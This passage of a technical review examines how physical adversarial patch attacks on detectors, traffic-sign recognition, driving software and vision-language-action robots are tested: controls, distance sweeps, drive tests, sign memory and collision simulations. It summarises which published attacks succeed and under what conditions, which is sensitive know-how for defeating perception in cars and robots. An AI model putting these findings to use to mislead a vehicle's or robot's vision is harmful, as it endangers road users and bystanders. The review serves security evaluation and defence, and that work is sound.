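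The table gives detection rates at each distance, calculated from the published counts and averaged over the lamps and placements.

| Distance of vase behind sheet | No patch | White square | Objectness patch | Product patch, ImageNet | Product patch, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 inch | 18% | 99% | 100% | 72% | 21% |
| 5 inches | 90% | 91% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| 10 inches | 100% | 48% | 67% | 25% | 37% |
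| 15 inches | 80% | 25% | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| 20 inches | 100% | 6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Score | 0 | 0.241 | 0.135 | 0.424 | 0.536 |

The objectness patch lowered detection by 13.5 percentage points compared with the bare vase, but a blank white square of paper lowered it by 24.1 points. On average, the patch's pattern therefore made the vase easier to detect than blank paper did. A tester who compared the patch only with the bare vase could mistake it for a weak but working attack.

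The same control gives evidence that the strongest patch's pattern helped hide the vase, since the patch scored 0.295 above the white square. It hid the vase more often than the white square did in 10 of the 20 conditions and less often in one. The other nine were ties. In seven of those, the detector never found the vase with either patch, so the pattern could not have improved on the white square.

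Most of those ties come from the geometry, because the patch stayed 5 inches from the camera while the vase moved away behind it. With the vase 20 inches behind the sheet, a 2-inch patch blocks a strip about 10 inches wide at the vase's distance, so it may have covered most of the vase. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero suggest this explanation. Moving the object farther away in their test therefore also increased how much of it the patch blocked.

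The bare vase was photographed only in the central position, and those counts were reused for the other placement, although the ranking is the same with the central conditions alone. For one patch, in one condition, the detector drew two boxes around the vase in nearly every frame, giving 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting each frame at most once would raise that patch's score from 0.424 to about 0.47.

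The 500 frames provide less information than their number suggests, because the detector produces nearly the same results on nearly identical frames. In 65 of the 80 combinations of patch and condition, it found the vase in either under 5% or over 95% of the frames. Testing more conditions would have been a better use of the time.

A control has to match the patch in size as well. *Area is all you need* (Niederhut, 2023) argues that much of the historical improvement in attacks on person detectors came from larger patterns. A volunteer wore four shirts with patches of 35 by 25 or 25 by 19 centimetres, and a control shirt with a checkerboard. YOLOv2 always detected the volunteer in the checkerboard shirt, with an average confidence of 0.83. Two of the patched shirts hid the volunteer in 0% and 2% of frames but lowered average confidence to 0.70 and 0.64. Without the checkerboard, it would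 be unclear whether those two patterns had any effect. But one control can't match two sizes, so the comparison between large and small patches would be stronger with a checkerboard of each size.

### Patches on a screen

Patches printed and mounted by hand vary slightly in position, and volunteers never stand exactly the same way twice. Bagley and colleagues, in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, avoided both problems by putting a digital screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities. They recorded each cut-out from 2 to 9 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees above and below.

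Their controls were a black screen and a patch of random noise. They compared these with AdvPatch and with two new patches made of larger blocks of colour, which should remain visible when the patch appears small in the image. They averaged the detector's highest score in each frame for each patch, so the results are mean scores, not success rates.

The new patches beat AdvPatch at most distances. With the controls, the cut-outs became harder to detect as the camera moved away, and the adversarial patches generally had less additional effect, though some curves had large spikes that broke this trend. The attacks only roughly followed the pattern Bagley and colleagues expected, which was to be strongest from straight ahead and weaken steadily to either side. Some patches still had an effect at extreme angles.

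They attribute the spikes to factors such as losses in the camera and ambient lighting. The laboratory had controlled lighting, so ambient lighting is hard to accept as a cause without measurements. Small changes in how the image lines up with the sensor's pixels, or in how the detector resizes it, could also cause the spikes. Setting up the camera again at the same distances would show whether they return. If they do, they come from the patch and the scene, and a test at only two or three distances could easily include one.

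Tests on a screen are repeatable, but a screen emits light while paper and cloth reflect it, so the screen's brightness barely changes with the lighting and theirs does. A matt white surface has a luminance of about ρE ÷ π, where ρ is the share of light it reflects and E is the light falling on it in lux. White paper that reflects 80% has a luminance of about 127 candelas per square metre at 500 lux and 1,270 at 5,000 lux. A screen set to 300 candelas per square metre stays close to that at both light levels, so it is more than twice as bright as the paper at 500 lux and less than a quarter as bright at 5,000 lux.

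A lighting sweep can give the wrong trend if the patch is shown on a screen instead of printed. As the room gets brighter, a printed patch and the wearer's clothes brighten together, but a screen fades relative to the clothes. The tester can reduce this error by holding a white card beside the screen and adjusting the screen to match the card's brightness at every light level. The screen still won't reproduce folds in cloth or the way a print's gloss changes with angle.

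The black control has a related weakness because a black screen emits almost no light, so it differs from the glowing adversarial patches in brightness as well as pattern. Random noise with the same average brightness as the patches is a fairer comparison.

Screens are most useful for comparing many patches under the same conditions. The tester can then print the best few and repeat part of the sweep, including the conditions that gave surprising results on the screen. Bagley and colleagues also tested one new patch and AdvPatch on real people in a range of poses. Both patches suppressed detection only some of the time and failed under most changes of position and rotation. The poses only roughly matched between the two patches, so the scores can't be used to rank them. Bagley and colleagues also ran physical tests on detectors other than the one used to make the patches, but left out the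 results because they were not good enough. They would have helped readers judge how far the screen results apply to unknown detectors.

### Presenting a sweep as a map

A map shows the result in each tested condition and leaves untested conditions blank. This one shows how LISA-CNN classified the stop sign with graffiti-like stickers, which were meant to make the model output "Speed Limit 45".

| Distance | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
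|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ft | Stop | Stop | Speed 45 | Yield | Stop |
| 10 ft | Speed 45 | Speed 45 | Stop | | |
| 15 ft | Speed 45 | Speed 45 | | | |
| 20 ft | Speed 45 | Speed 45 | | | |
| 25 ft | Speed 45 | | | | |
| 30 ft | Speed 45 | | | | |
| 40 ft | Speed 45 | | | | |

The published success rate is 67%, but the map shows that the attack succeeded in only one of the five positions at 5 feet and in all seven at 15 feet or farther. A third of the positions were at 5 feet, which lowers the average. The same photographs give a success rate of 84% if each distance has equal weight, and 86% if only the head-on positions are counted.

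With repeated photographs, each cell of the map should show the number of photographs and the miss rates for the patch and the controls. A single colour for attack gain would hide too much, because a gain of zero can mean either that the patch never works there or that the model fails even without it. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero acknowledge the same limitation in their score. *AdvScene* uses reconstructed scenes to produce much denser maps for a fixed patch.

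A report that also gives a single overall number should state how it weights the conditions. The weighted gain is Σ wₑ(aₑ − cₑ), where aₑ and cₑ are the failure rates with the patch and the control in condition e, and the weights wₑ add up to 1. The tester should set the weights before seeing the results, based on how often the product operates in each condition.

The vase experiment shows how much the choice of distances and lighting can affect a patch's score. At 1 inch, the detector usually missed the bare vase but found it almost every time with the white square in front. Leaving out that distance raises the white square's score from 0.241 to 0.503 and the objectness patch's from 0.135 to 0.373. It also shrinks the gap between the two strongest patches from 0.112 to 0.015. The objectness patch scores slightly below zero under the LED alone and 0.275 under the halogen bulb.

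## Testing from a moving vehicle or camera

A camera on a moving car records views from nearly every distance along its path instead of a chosen few, but the tester has less control than in a stationary sweep. The views always come in the same order, usually from far to near, and the light, the background and the camera's settings can change during the drive.

### What motion changes

As a car approaches a sign, the sign's width in the image grows slowly at first and then quickly. A sign L metres wide at a distance of d metres spans fL ÷ d pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. This is a rearrangement of the formula for checking a pasted patch's size. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide spans 15 pixels at 50 metres and 75 pixels at 10 metres. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and 20 frames a second, the camera records a frame every 0.75 metres, or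 about 53 frames over those 40 metres. The sign is less than 25 pixels wide in half of them.

Motion blur is worst close to the sign. If the sign stands X metres to the side of the camera's path and the car travels at v metres per second, the sign moves across the image at fXv ÷ d² pixels per second. With X at 3 metres and an exposure of 1/100 of a second, the example sign smears by about 0.2 pixels at 50 metres and 4.5 pixels at 10 metres. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the smear at 10 metres is less than half a pixel. At the faster speed, a dusk exposure of 1/30 of a second would smear the sign by 15 pixels at 10 metres, a fifth of its width.

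Vibration turns the camera slightly, which shifts the whole image. A turn of 5 degrees per second adds about 0.9 pixels of blur during a 1/100-second exposure. The blur is the same at any distance, so it hides more of the sign's detail when the sign appears small in the image. Attack designers don't always prepare for either kind of blur. The widely used EOT settings that Wang and colleagues list include rotation, scale and noise, but not motion blur.

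The sign's background and mounting also affect the result. In outdoor recordings for *Seeing isn't Believing*, a hiding attack succeeded in 77% of frames when the stop sign had no pole and 53% when it had one. Height can matter more. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) raised an altered speed-limit sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres. At 25 to 30 metres away, the rate at which the detector reported their chosen wrong class rose from 3% to 57%, but within 10 metres it fell by 45%. A sign leaning against a box is therefore a poor substitute for one on a normal post.

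### Slowing down near the sign

The extra close frames from a car that slows down shift the frame average and can also change how two attacks compare. Suppose the example car drives from 50 to 10 metres, and a hiding attack succeeds in 90% of frames beyond 20 metres and 30% of closer ones. An appearing attack has these rates reversed. The table compares a drive at a steady 15 metres per second with one that slows to 5 metres per second for the last 10 metres.

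| | Steady speed | Slowing at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from 50 to 20 m | 40 | 40 |
| Frames from 20 to 10 m | about 13 | 40 |
| Hiding attack, frame average | 75% | 60% |
| Appearing attack, frame average | 45% | 60% |

The hiding attack appears much stronger than the other attack at a steady speed, but the two appear equal when the car slows down. Weighting each frame by the distance the car covered removes this effect of speed. The weighted rate is Σ vᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ is the speed at frame i and sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On both drives, it is 75% for the hiding attack and 45% for the other. A tester who cares about how long the sign stays hidden should weight by time instead and report the speed at each distance.

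### Running the test

Tests should take place on a closed track or in an empty car park, because an altered sign on a public road could mislead other drivers and their cars. One person should drive while another handles the recording. If the patch is meant to hide a pedestrian, a dummy should carry it.

Recording should start before the detector can find the clean sign, so that the test measures how much the attack delays detection. The car should follow a marked line, because its sideways distance from the sign affects the viewing angle. A sign 3 metres to the side is about 3 degrees off the camera's path at 50 metres and 17 degrees off at 10 metres. Testers should record turns in separate passes.

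Testers need to know the distance to the target in every frame. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, so cones at measured distances are a useful check. The width formula also gives the distance, but it works well only at close range. For the example sign, a one-pixel error in the measured width changes the calculated distance by about 3 metres at 50 metres and 13 centimetres at 10 metres.

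The tester can't randomise the order of distances within a pass, but can randomise the order of passes within each block, as in a stationary sweep. A block might contain one pass each with a clean sign, a control patch and the adversarial patch, all at the same target speed. Repeating the blocks keeps a chance event, such as the sun coming out halfway through one approach, from being mistaken for an effect of distance.

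Before looking at the model's output, the tester should fix the start and end distances and the rule for extracting frames. Scoring every frame is simplest. If the product processes only every third frame, the tester can do the same, starting from a random frame. No two passes produce exactly matching frames, so the tester has to compare clean and attacked signs within distance bins and calculate an attack gain for each bin.

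Drone tests use the same approach but cost more. Du and colleagues recorded both parked and moving cars, but they could not test every combination of patch, light and motion because of uncontrollable conditions and the cost of flights, including civil aviation approval.

### The first road-sign drives

After their stationary tests, Eykholt and colleagues mounted a smartphone on a car, started recording about 250 feet (76 metres) from a stop sign and drove straight towards it at 0 to 20 miles per hour (up to 32 km/h). They cropped the sign by hand from every tenth frame and ran the classifier on each crop. Using every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

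LISA-CNN classified a clean sign correctly in every frame extracted from two consecutive passes. With abstract stickers on the sign, it output the attackers' chosen class, "Speed Limit 45", in 84.8% of extracted frames. A printed poster covering the whole sign succeeded in 100% of frames. In a similar two-pass test of GTSRB-CNN, the stickers succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

The 84.8% is good evidence that the stickers could work from a moving car, but it's a rough estimate of how often. Eykholt and colleagues don't give the number of frames, and the figure could come from as few as 33, with 28 successes. Taking every tenth frame also doesn't make the frames independent, because at 20 miles per hour and 30 frames a second, the extracted frames are only 3 metres apart. The range of speeds includes zero, and a stationary car records the same view repeatedly, so the percentage depends partly on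 where the car slowed down.

Cropping by hand matters more. It had already helped the same stickers in still photographs, and a car has to find the sign itself.

### Drives against detectors

In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) removed the need for cropping by attacking a detector, Faster R-CNN. They put a printed adversarial stop sign next to a real one in a car park and drove towards both from about 200 feet (61 metres). They scored every frame and ignored detections with confidence below 0.30.

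| Intended wrong class | Frames | Intended class reported | Nothing reported | Stop sign reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 (47%) | 214 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 (36%) | 284 | 0 |
| Any | 367 | 6 (as a bird) | 361 | 0 |

The detector found the real sign in every frame. Because both signs were in the same frames, differences in weather, speed or blur between passes can't explain the result. Adding a printed copy of an ordinary stop sign would have shown whether the print itself was harder to detect. A test of a whole car would have to leave out the real sign, because the car could respond to it.

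These signs ranked differently on the drives than in the indoor photographs. The "person" sign produced its intended class in 87% of indoor photographs and 47% of drive frames. The sign with no chosen class prevented a correct detection in 73% of indoor photographs and every drive frame. Distance, rather than motion, may explain the difference, because the indoor photographs were taken from at most 40 feet away and the drives started at 200 feet. It would be fairer to compare the photographs with only the drive frames taken within 40 feet of the sign.

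*Seeing isn't Believing* compared two speeds, starting 25 metres from the sign.

| Attack and route | 6 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, straight road | 75% | 72% |
| Hiding, left turn | 64% | 60% |
| Appearing, straight road | 63% | 76% |
| Appearing, left turn | 81% | 78% |

These rates show no consistent loss at the higher speed. But the paper gives no frame or pass counts for the drives, so even the 13-point rise could be a difference between two recordings rather than an effect of speed. A passenger also pointed the phone towards the sign, which keeps the sign in view and can reduce its sideways blur. With a fixed, forward-facing camera that records images 1,280 pixels wide, the centre of the example sign would leave the image about 4.7 metres before the car reached the sign.

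In separate recordings, the same team reported the best success rate over any 100 consecutive frames, which last 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. Outdoors, most of the hiding patterns exceeded 93% against YOLOv3 on this measure, although overall rates were as low as 53%. The measure selects the most favourable part of a recording. Its meaning also changes with speed, because 100 frames cover less than 6 metres at 6 km/h but about 28 metres at 30 km/h, which is longer than the whole approach.

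Jia and colleagues drove at 20 to 30 km/h over the last 30 metres and scored between 525 and 824 frames per attack. Their hiding attack succeeded in 96% of frames, and the attack that aimed for a chosen wrong class succeeded in 93%. The 93% is surprisingly high because, in their slower recordings of a sign 1.5 metres up, the same attack succeeded in 54% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and 3% at 25 to 30 metres. At those rates, a drive at constant speed would average only 76%, even if the attack succeeded in every frame within 20 metres.

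A likely reason for the higher average is that this attack's success rate is calculated only over frames in which the detector recognises the clean sign. The detector did much worse on clean signs beyond 25 metres, so the calculation may have excluded many of the frames in which the attack did worst. A higher sign or slower driving near it could also have raised the average. A table of frames and successes by distance would settle the question.

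More recent work reports distance in more detail than speed. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, filmed posters designed to make detectors report traffic signs that weren't there. They matched the camera's focal length and resolution to those used in Baidu Apollo, a driving system, and measured the light. Against YOLOv4, the stop-sign poster succeeded in 100% of frames within 10 metres and 17% at 25 to 30 metres. The published average of 64% gives each 5-metre band equal weight, so extra frames near the poster would not inflate it. They don't report how fast the camera moved.

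Ma and colleagues also drove two production cars past their posters ten times per scenario, and the cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. They moved the car away between runs because such systems can remember signs. The 97% is a share of runs, so it can't be compared with an average over frames.

Some papers from 2026 don't test motion or don't report the details needed to judge it. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a defence on still photographs taken from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. A car at 50 km/h travels from the farthest of these distances to the nearest in about 0.3 seconds. Zhu and colleagues also target autonomous driving, but report no speeds, distances or frame counts for their printed patches.

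### From walking pace to road speed

Cao and colleagues drove a car at about 7 km/h and filmed a person holding a printed patch. The detector reliably found the person when they held blank paper, but missed them for up to 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, when they held the patch. With three earlier patches, it missed them for 12 consecutive frames at most. The car travels about 4.5 metres in 2.3 seconds at that speed. If the patch worked over the same distance at 50 km/h, the detector would miss the person for 0.3 seconds, or about 10 frames. By then the car would be too close to stop, and the detector would have had the whole earlier approach to find the person. The slow test shows that the patch works at close range, but not that it would cause a collision at road speed.

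That conversion also assumes that speed changes only the number of frames. A tester can check this by keeping every seventh frame from a 7 km/h pass, which gives roughly the frame spacing at 50 km/h, and comparing the result with a real 50 km/h pass. Any difference that repeats across passes would come from blur, vibration, exposure or something else that changes with speed. The clean sign needs the same comparison, because blur can make it harder to detect too.

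Published results differ on whether speed affects attack success. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024), which attacked signs with fluorescent ink and an ultraviolet lamp, found success rates above 93% on four classifiers at speeds below 10 km/h. Above that speed, the rates stayed stable on two classifiers and dropped significantly on the other two. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found no noticeable relationship between speed and success, although its attack became stronger as the car approached. Both attacks use light, so neither result is strong evidence about printed patches, whose fine detail may blur differently.

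Where fast driving isn't possible, simulated blur can partly replace it if the tester calibrates the blur on the road. *TPatch* (2024), a study of a patch that stays inactive until an attacker triggers it, estimated blur from images taken at 40 to 60 km/h in low light. It then applied that blur to 500 test images to check that ordinary driving would not trigger the patch by accident, and simulated vibration separately. A similar calibration would help with a printed sign filmed at walking pace, if the camera, lens and exposure match those used on the road.

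Tests with a hand-held camera could overstate or understate an attack's success from a car, because a person can keep the sign centred and in focus but also shakes the camera in ways a windscreen mount does not. Tests with reduced-size signs can't replace a drive either. *The Outline of Deception* used signs printed on A4 paper, whose short side at 5 metres looks as wide as a 0.75-metre sign at about 18 metres. This reproduces the number of pixels on the sign, but not the blur, vibration or changing light of driving towards a full-size sign.

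## Judging the whole system instead of single frames

System-level tests score complete runs by what the car, robot or alarm does, because a car doesn't respond to each video frame separately. A car that has already registered a stop sign may still stop even if it then misses the sign in hundreds of frames, but a few misses just before it must brake can send it through the junction.

### Between detection and action

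A tracker starts a track after several consecutive detections and deletes it after several consecutive misses. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses three detections and five misses, while one research tracker uses four and 40. At 20 frames per second, the research tracker keeps a sign for two seconds after the last detection. Some cars also store detected signs for longer, compare the model's output with a planned route, or brake on readings from a separate sensor.

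Braking distance determines which missed detections matter. A car travelling at v m/s and slowing at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 35 mph (56 km/h), that is about 20 metres with hard braking of 6 m/s² and 36 metres with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s². A car that first detects a stop sign at 10 metres will therefore cross the stop line, but losing the detection at that distance may do no harm if the car is already braking.

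### Stop signs in a driving simulation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether hiding a stop sign from a detector makes a car run the sign. They placed printed signs beside a real road, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them in each of nine distance bands. Then they drove a simulated car towards a stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The car had a tracker, a route planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They ran each attack ten times at 25, 30 and 35 mph and counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line.

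None of the five combinations of attack and detector caused a violation, even though RP2, the attack from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, had an average success rate of 71% against YOLOv2 across the distance bands. The clean sign's results show why the 71% is misleading.

| Distance | Clean sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 0% | 42% |
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 10% |
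| 10 to 15 m | 29% | 24% |
| 15 to 20 m | 69% | 65% |
| 20 to 45 m (five bands) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of nine bands | 66% | 71% |

The average attack gain was only 5 points, because YOLOv2 couldn't detect even the clean sign beyond 20 metres. Nearly all the gain came within 10 metres, which is too close to matter for a car that needs about that distance to stop from 25 mph. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

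The team then remade two of the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. They compared violations only at speeds where the car always stopped for a clean sign.

| Attack and detector | Frame success, original and remade | Violations with the remade attack |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71%, 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53%, 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41%, 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

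FTE is the attack by Jia and colleagues. The remade RP2 caused a violation in every run at 35 mph with a frame success rate of 62%, while the original RP2 caused none despite a higher frame success rate of 71%. The 10% result at 25 mph came from a further modified pattern. The ordinary remade version caused no violations at that speed.

How hard the car brakes also affects the result. With Autoware's tracker settings, half the runs with the original FTE attack at 35 mph ended in violations when the car braked gently, and none did when it braked hard. The attack may not have caused all of those violations, because gentle braking has to start about 36 metres from the stop line, and YOLOv5 found the clean sign in only 25% of frames at 35 to 40 metres. Wang and colleagues don't report how the car did with a clean sign in this test.

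Deleting detections at random also makes long gaps rarer than they may be on a real drive. If the detector misses 60% of frames independently, it has about an 8% chance of missing any given five frames in a row. If the same misses come in long streaks, the tracker is much more likely to drop the sign. Random deletion could therefore have made some attacks look too weak, but an attack that leaves the sign visible in nearly every frame before the braking point would still fail.

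The finding of no violations applies to stop signs. When the team tested an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average. They don't report a collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it's unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused.

### The sign-memory experiment

The trackers in that simulation drop a sign within a few seconds. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that some commercial cars store it much longer. They parked each of four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, showed it a roadside sign for 1 or 3 seconds, and hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been.

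The researchers tested for memory differently depending on the type of sign. A car that remembered a stop sign would no longer display it after passing the sign's location. Cars that recognise speed limits display a new limit only after passing the sign, so the researchers checked whether the limit then appeared.

The researchers repeated each combination of display time and waiting time three times. Three of the four cars retained the sign in every run, even after 60 seconds, and cleared it only after passing its position. The fourth car never retained it. Sixty seconds was the longest wait tested, so the cars may retain signs for longer. Stored maps can't explain the result, because the researchers had put the signs up temporarily on the roof of a car park. But the cars were stationary when they detected the sign, and a moving car might need longer to detect one.

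With this kind of memory, a hiding attack fails if the car registers the sign even once on the approach. The same memory helps an appearing attack, because a single false detection can put a sign on the display.

### Two measures that include memory

Wang and colleagues turned this difference into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. Suppose a detector can find a clean sign from d metres away, and the car travels at v metres per second and needs t seconds to memorise a sign. The approach then contains m = d ÷ (vt) memory intervals, and the attack's success rates in those intervals are f₁, f₂, …, f_m.

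A hiding attack has to succeed in all of them. If the intervals are independent, the chance of this is the product of the rates:

SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m.

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every interval, so its success rate is one minus the chance of that:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m).

If the success rate is 50% in each of five intervals, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and SysAA is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both attacks.

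Testers usually measure success in distance bands that don't match the memory intervals. If there are n equal bands, each contains m ÷ n intervals, so the formulas raise each band's term to the power m ÷ n. If the detector always finds the sign in any one band, SysHA is still zero. The invented drive in the earlier five-band example had a frame ASR of 60%, but its SysHA would be zero because the detector never missed the sign in the nearest band.

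The researchers applied SysHA to three known hiding attacks, using printed signs outdoors at up to 30 metres. Each attack was built with full access to the detector it targeted. SIB is the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*.

| Attack and detector | Average frame success | Lowest rate in any 5-metre band | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB, YOLOv3 | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
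| FTE, YOLOv5 | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

These SysHA values are averages over three speeds and 20 possible memorising times, from 0.05 to 1 second, because nobody outside the manufacturers knows the true time. For RP2, the formula gives almost zero at 0.05 seconds and about 20% at 1 second and 35 mph, so a tester who reports SysHA should also give the speed and memorising time, or show a range.

The two measures can also rank the same attacks in opposite order. Measured by average frame success, the SIB hiding attack was about three times as effective as the appearing attack from the same paper. With memory included, the hiding attack scored 45.1% and the appearing attack 87.6%.

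Both formulas treat the share of missed frames as the chance that the car fails to register the sign in an interval, but the two can be very different. If the detector misses 10 of 20 frames, a car that needs one detection will register the sign, while a car that needs 15 won't.

### When successes are not independent

Multiplying the rates assumes that the intervals are independent. On a real drive, the print, the camera and much of the lighting stay the same, so an attack that succeeds in one interval may well succeed in the next. Suppose that each of the five intervals has a 50% success rate, but each interval after the first has a 90% chance of the same result as the one before. The attack then hides the sign throughout the approach with a probability of 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%, compared with 3% if the intervals were independent. By the same calculation, the appearing attack's rate falls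 from 97% to 67%. If the result never changes during a run, both rates are 50%.

Persistence can't help an attack much if it has a weak band, because the chance that the detector misses every frame on the approach can't exceed its miss rate in any one band. If the system needs only one detected frame to remember the object, RP2 can't succeed in more than 10% of runs, or FTE in more than 3.1%, however strongly the intervals depend on each other. This objection therefore has little effect on their low scores. It matters more for SIB, whose weakest band would allow a success rate of up to 56.6%.

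Tests on real cars also suggest that an attack's success isn't independent from one run to the next. When Wang and colleagues tested printed hiding attacks on the four cars, each of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three. The same three attacks had an average SysHA of 12.6% on detectors they weren't made for. If every run had an independent 12.6% chance of success, about 10 of the 30 combinations should have given mixed results, but none did. A SysHA of 12.6% may therefore be closer to the share of attack-and-car pairings that work than to the chance of success on each drive.

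Agreement between runs doesn't directly measure dependence between intervals within a run. If an attack's success rate on a particular car is near 0% or 100% in every interval, the runs will mostly agree, but multiplying the rates will still give the right answer. With an open detector, a tester can check for dependence by recording several complete passes and counting how often the attack hides the sign in every interval of the same pass. If that happens in 8 of 20 passes but the product of the interval rates is 3%, the product understates how often the attack succeeds over a whole pass.

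### Stops, steering and collisions

A single false detection may be enough to put a sign on the dashboard, but to make a car brake, the detection must come early. Ma and colleagues, whose posters fooled two production cars, also simulated a car that stops for signs. Their poster stopped it in all ten runs, while posters from three earlier attacks never did. They attribute the difference to detection range. In a separate outdoor test, the detector recognised the poster from SIB, one of the earlier attacks, as a stop sign only within about 15 metres, but recognised theirs from as far as 30. SysAA would overstate the earlier posters' success because it counts a detection even if it comes too late for the car to respond.

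Route information can cancel an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patches on simulated roads in front of three open-source driving programs. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three, but those designed to steer it changed only the path predicted by the model, and the car stayed in its lane. Two of the programs have a rule that steers the car towards the next point on the GPS route if the predicted path strays too far from it.

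The researchers then replaced the model's output in those two programs with a constant left turn, and the car still didn't leave its lane. This quick test is worth running before making any patch, because if that output can't change what the car does, a patch that produces the same output won't either. When they disabled the route rule in one program, the steering patch pushed the car out of its lane. In the other program, the patch still failed, probably because of the controller that turns the predicted path into steering.

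In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined what happens after a patch has fooled the model. They fed errors of the size reported for earlier patches directly into a simulated car running OpenPilot. With no safety features, all 120 runs with false distances to the car ahead ended in an accident, compared with 12 of 120 runs without an attack. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident if it had its own sensor, but only 19% if it used the same false distances. A simulated driver who took 2.5 seconds to react prevented 40% of accidents.

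Adding protections didn't always prevent more accidents. When the attack corrupted both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding independent emergency braking and a check that blocks extreme commands reduced this to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to emergency braking overriding the driver. Their results suggest the command check was responsible, because the driver and the check without emergency braking prevented just 38%. These figures all assume that the patch works, so they don't measure how often a printed patch would cause an accident.

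*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) compared false stop-sign reports with full stops in the same simulated runs. The researchers put a flower picture containing an adversarial pattern on pedestrians' shirts to make a driving program report a stop sign. With two stationary pedestrians, the program reported a stop sign about 26 times per run but never made a full stop because of one. When the pedestrians walked alongside the car, the program reported a stop sign about 22 times per run and stopped in 5 of 10 runs. The researchers suggest that the moving shirts stayed in view longer and slowed the car before it reached the junction.

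There is strong evidence that movement matters. Across all seven shirt designs, including plain ones, the car stopped in 19 of 70 runs with two moving pedestrians and in none of 70 with two stationary ones. The evidence for the adversarial pattern is weak. The flower with the pattern stopped the car in 5 of 10 runs, the same flower without it in 3 of 10, and ordinary shirts in 1 of 10, so the difference between the two flowers could easily be due to chance.

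Tests still need control patches when they measure collisions or missed stops. In *Off the Rails* (2026), an adversarial patch raised the simulated collision rate of two route-planning models from 16.7% to 33.3% on one recorded drive. On another model, a random pattern had an attack success rate of 100% without changing the collision rate. The reported collision rates are multiples of one-twelfth, so the increase to 33.3% may represent only two extra collisions.

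*RACF* (2026) measures how often a car stops at stop signs when software overlays a patch on them. The patch covers 90% to 100% of the sign, so a blank rectangle might work just as well, but the test doesn't include one as a control. The sample size is unclear because the paper reports 30 stops per setting but describes ten runs with two stops each, which would total 20.

### Task failure in robots

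Recent attacks on robots target models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The natural system-level score is whether the robot completes its task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real robot attempted two tasks, each 50 times without an attack and 50 times with one. The attack cut its success rate from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

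An unfamiliar object in view can also disrupt a robot, even without an adversarial pattern. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a 79.3% failure rate in its physical patch setting when the attacker doesn't know the victim model, compared with 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a clean one. The clean patch therefore added 16 points to the failure rate, and the adversarial pattern added about 40 more. This supports the paper's claim that the presence of a patch alone doesn't explain the failures.

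The same paper describes a useful check on a real robot arm. When the printed patch came into view, the arm moved to the attacker's chosen position and stopped. It resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. Repeating the test with the adversarial patch and a clean patch in random order would help separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of moving something in front of the camera.

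Physical robots can also tolerate some wrong outputs. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests that a real arm's smoothed movements and mechanical redundancy partly compensate for bad decisions that would quickly cause failure in simulation. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) measures how much an attack weakens by reporting the percentage of its simulated effect that remains on a real two-armed Aloha robot. Like other relative measures, that percentage should be reported with the underlying success rates.

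## Replacing physical trials with simulators and reconstructed scenes

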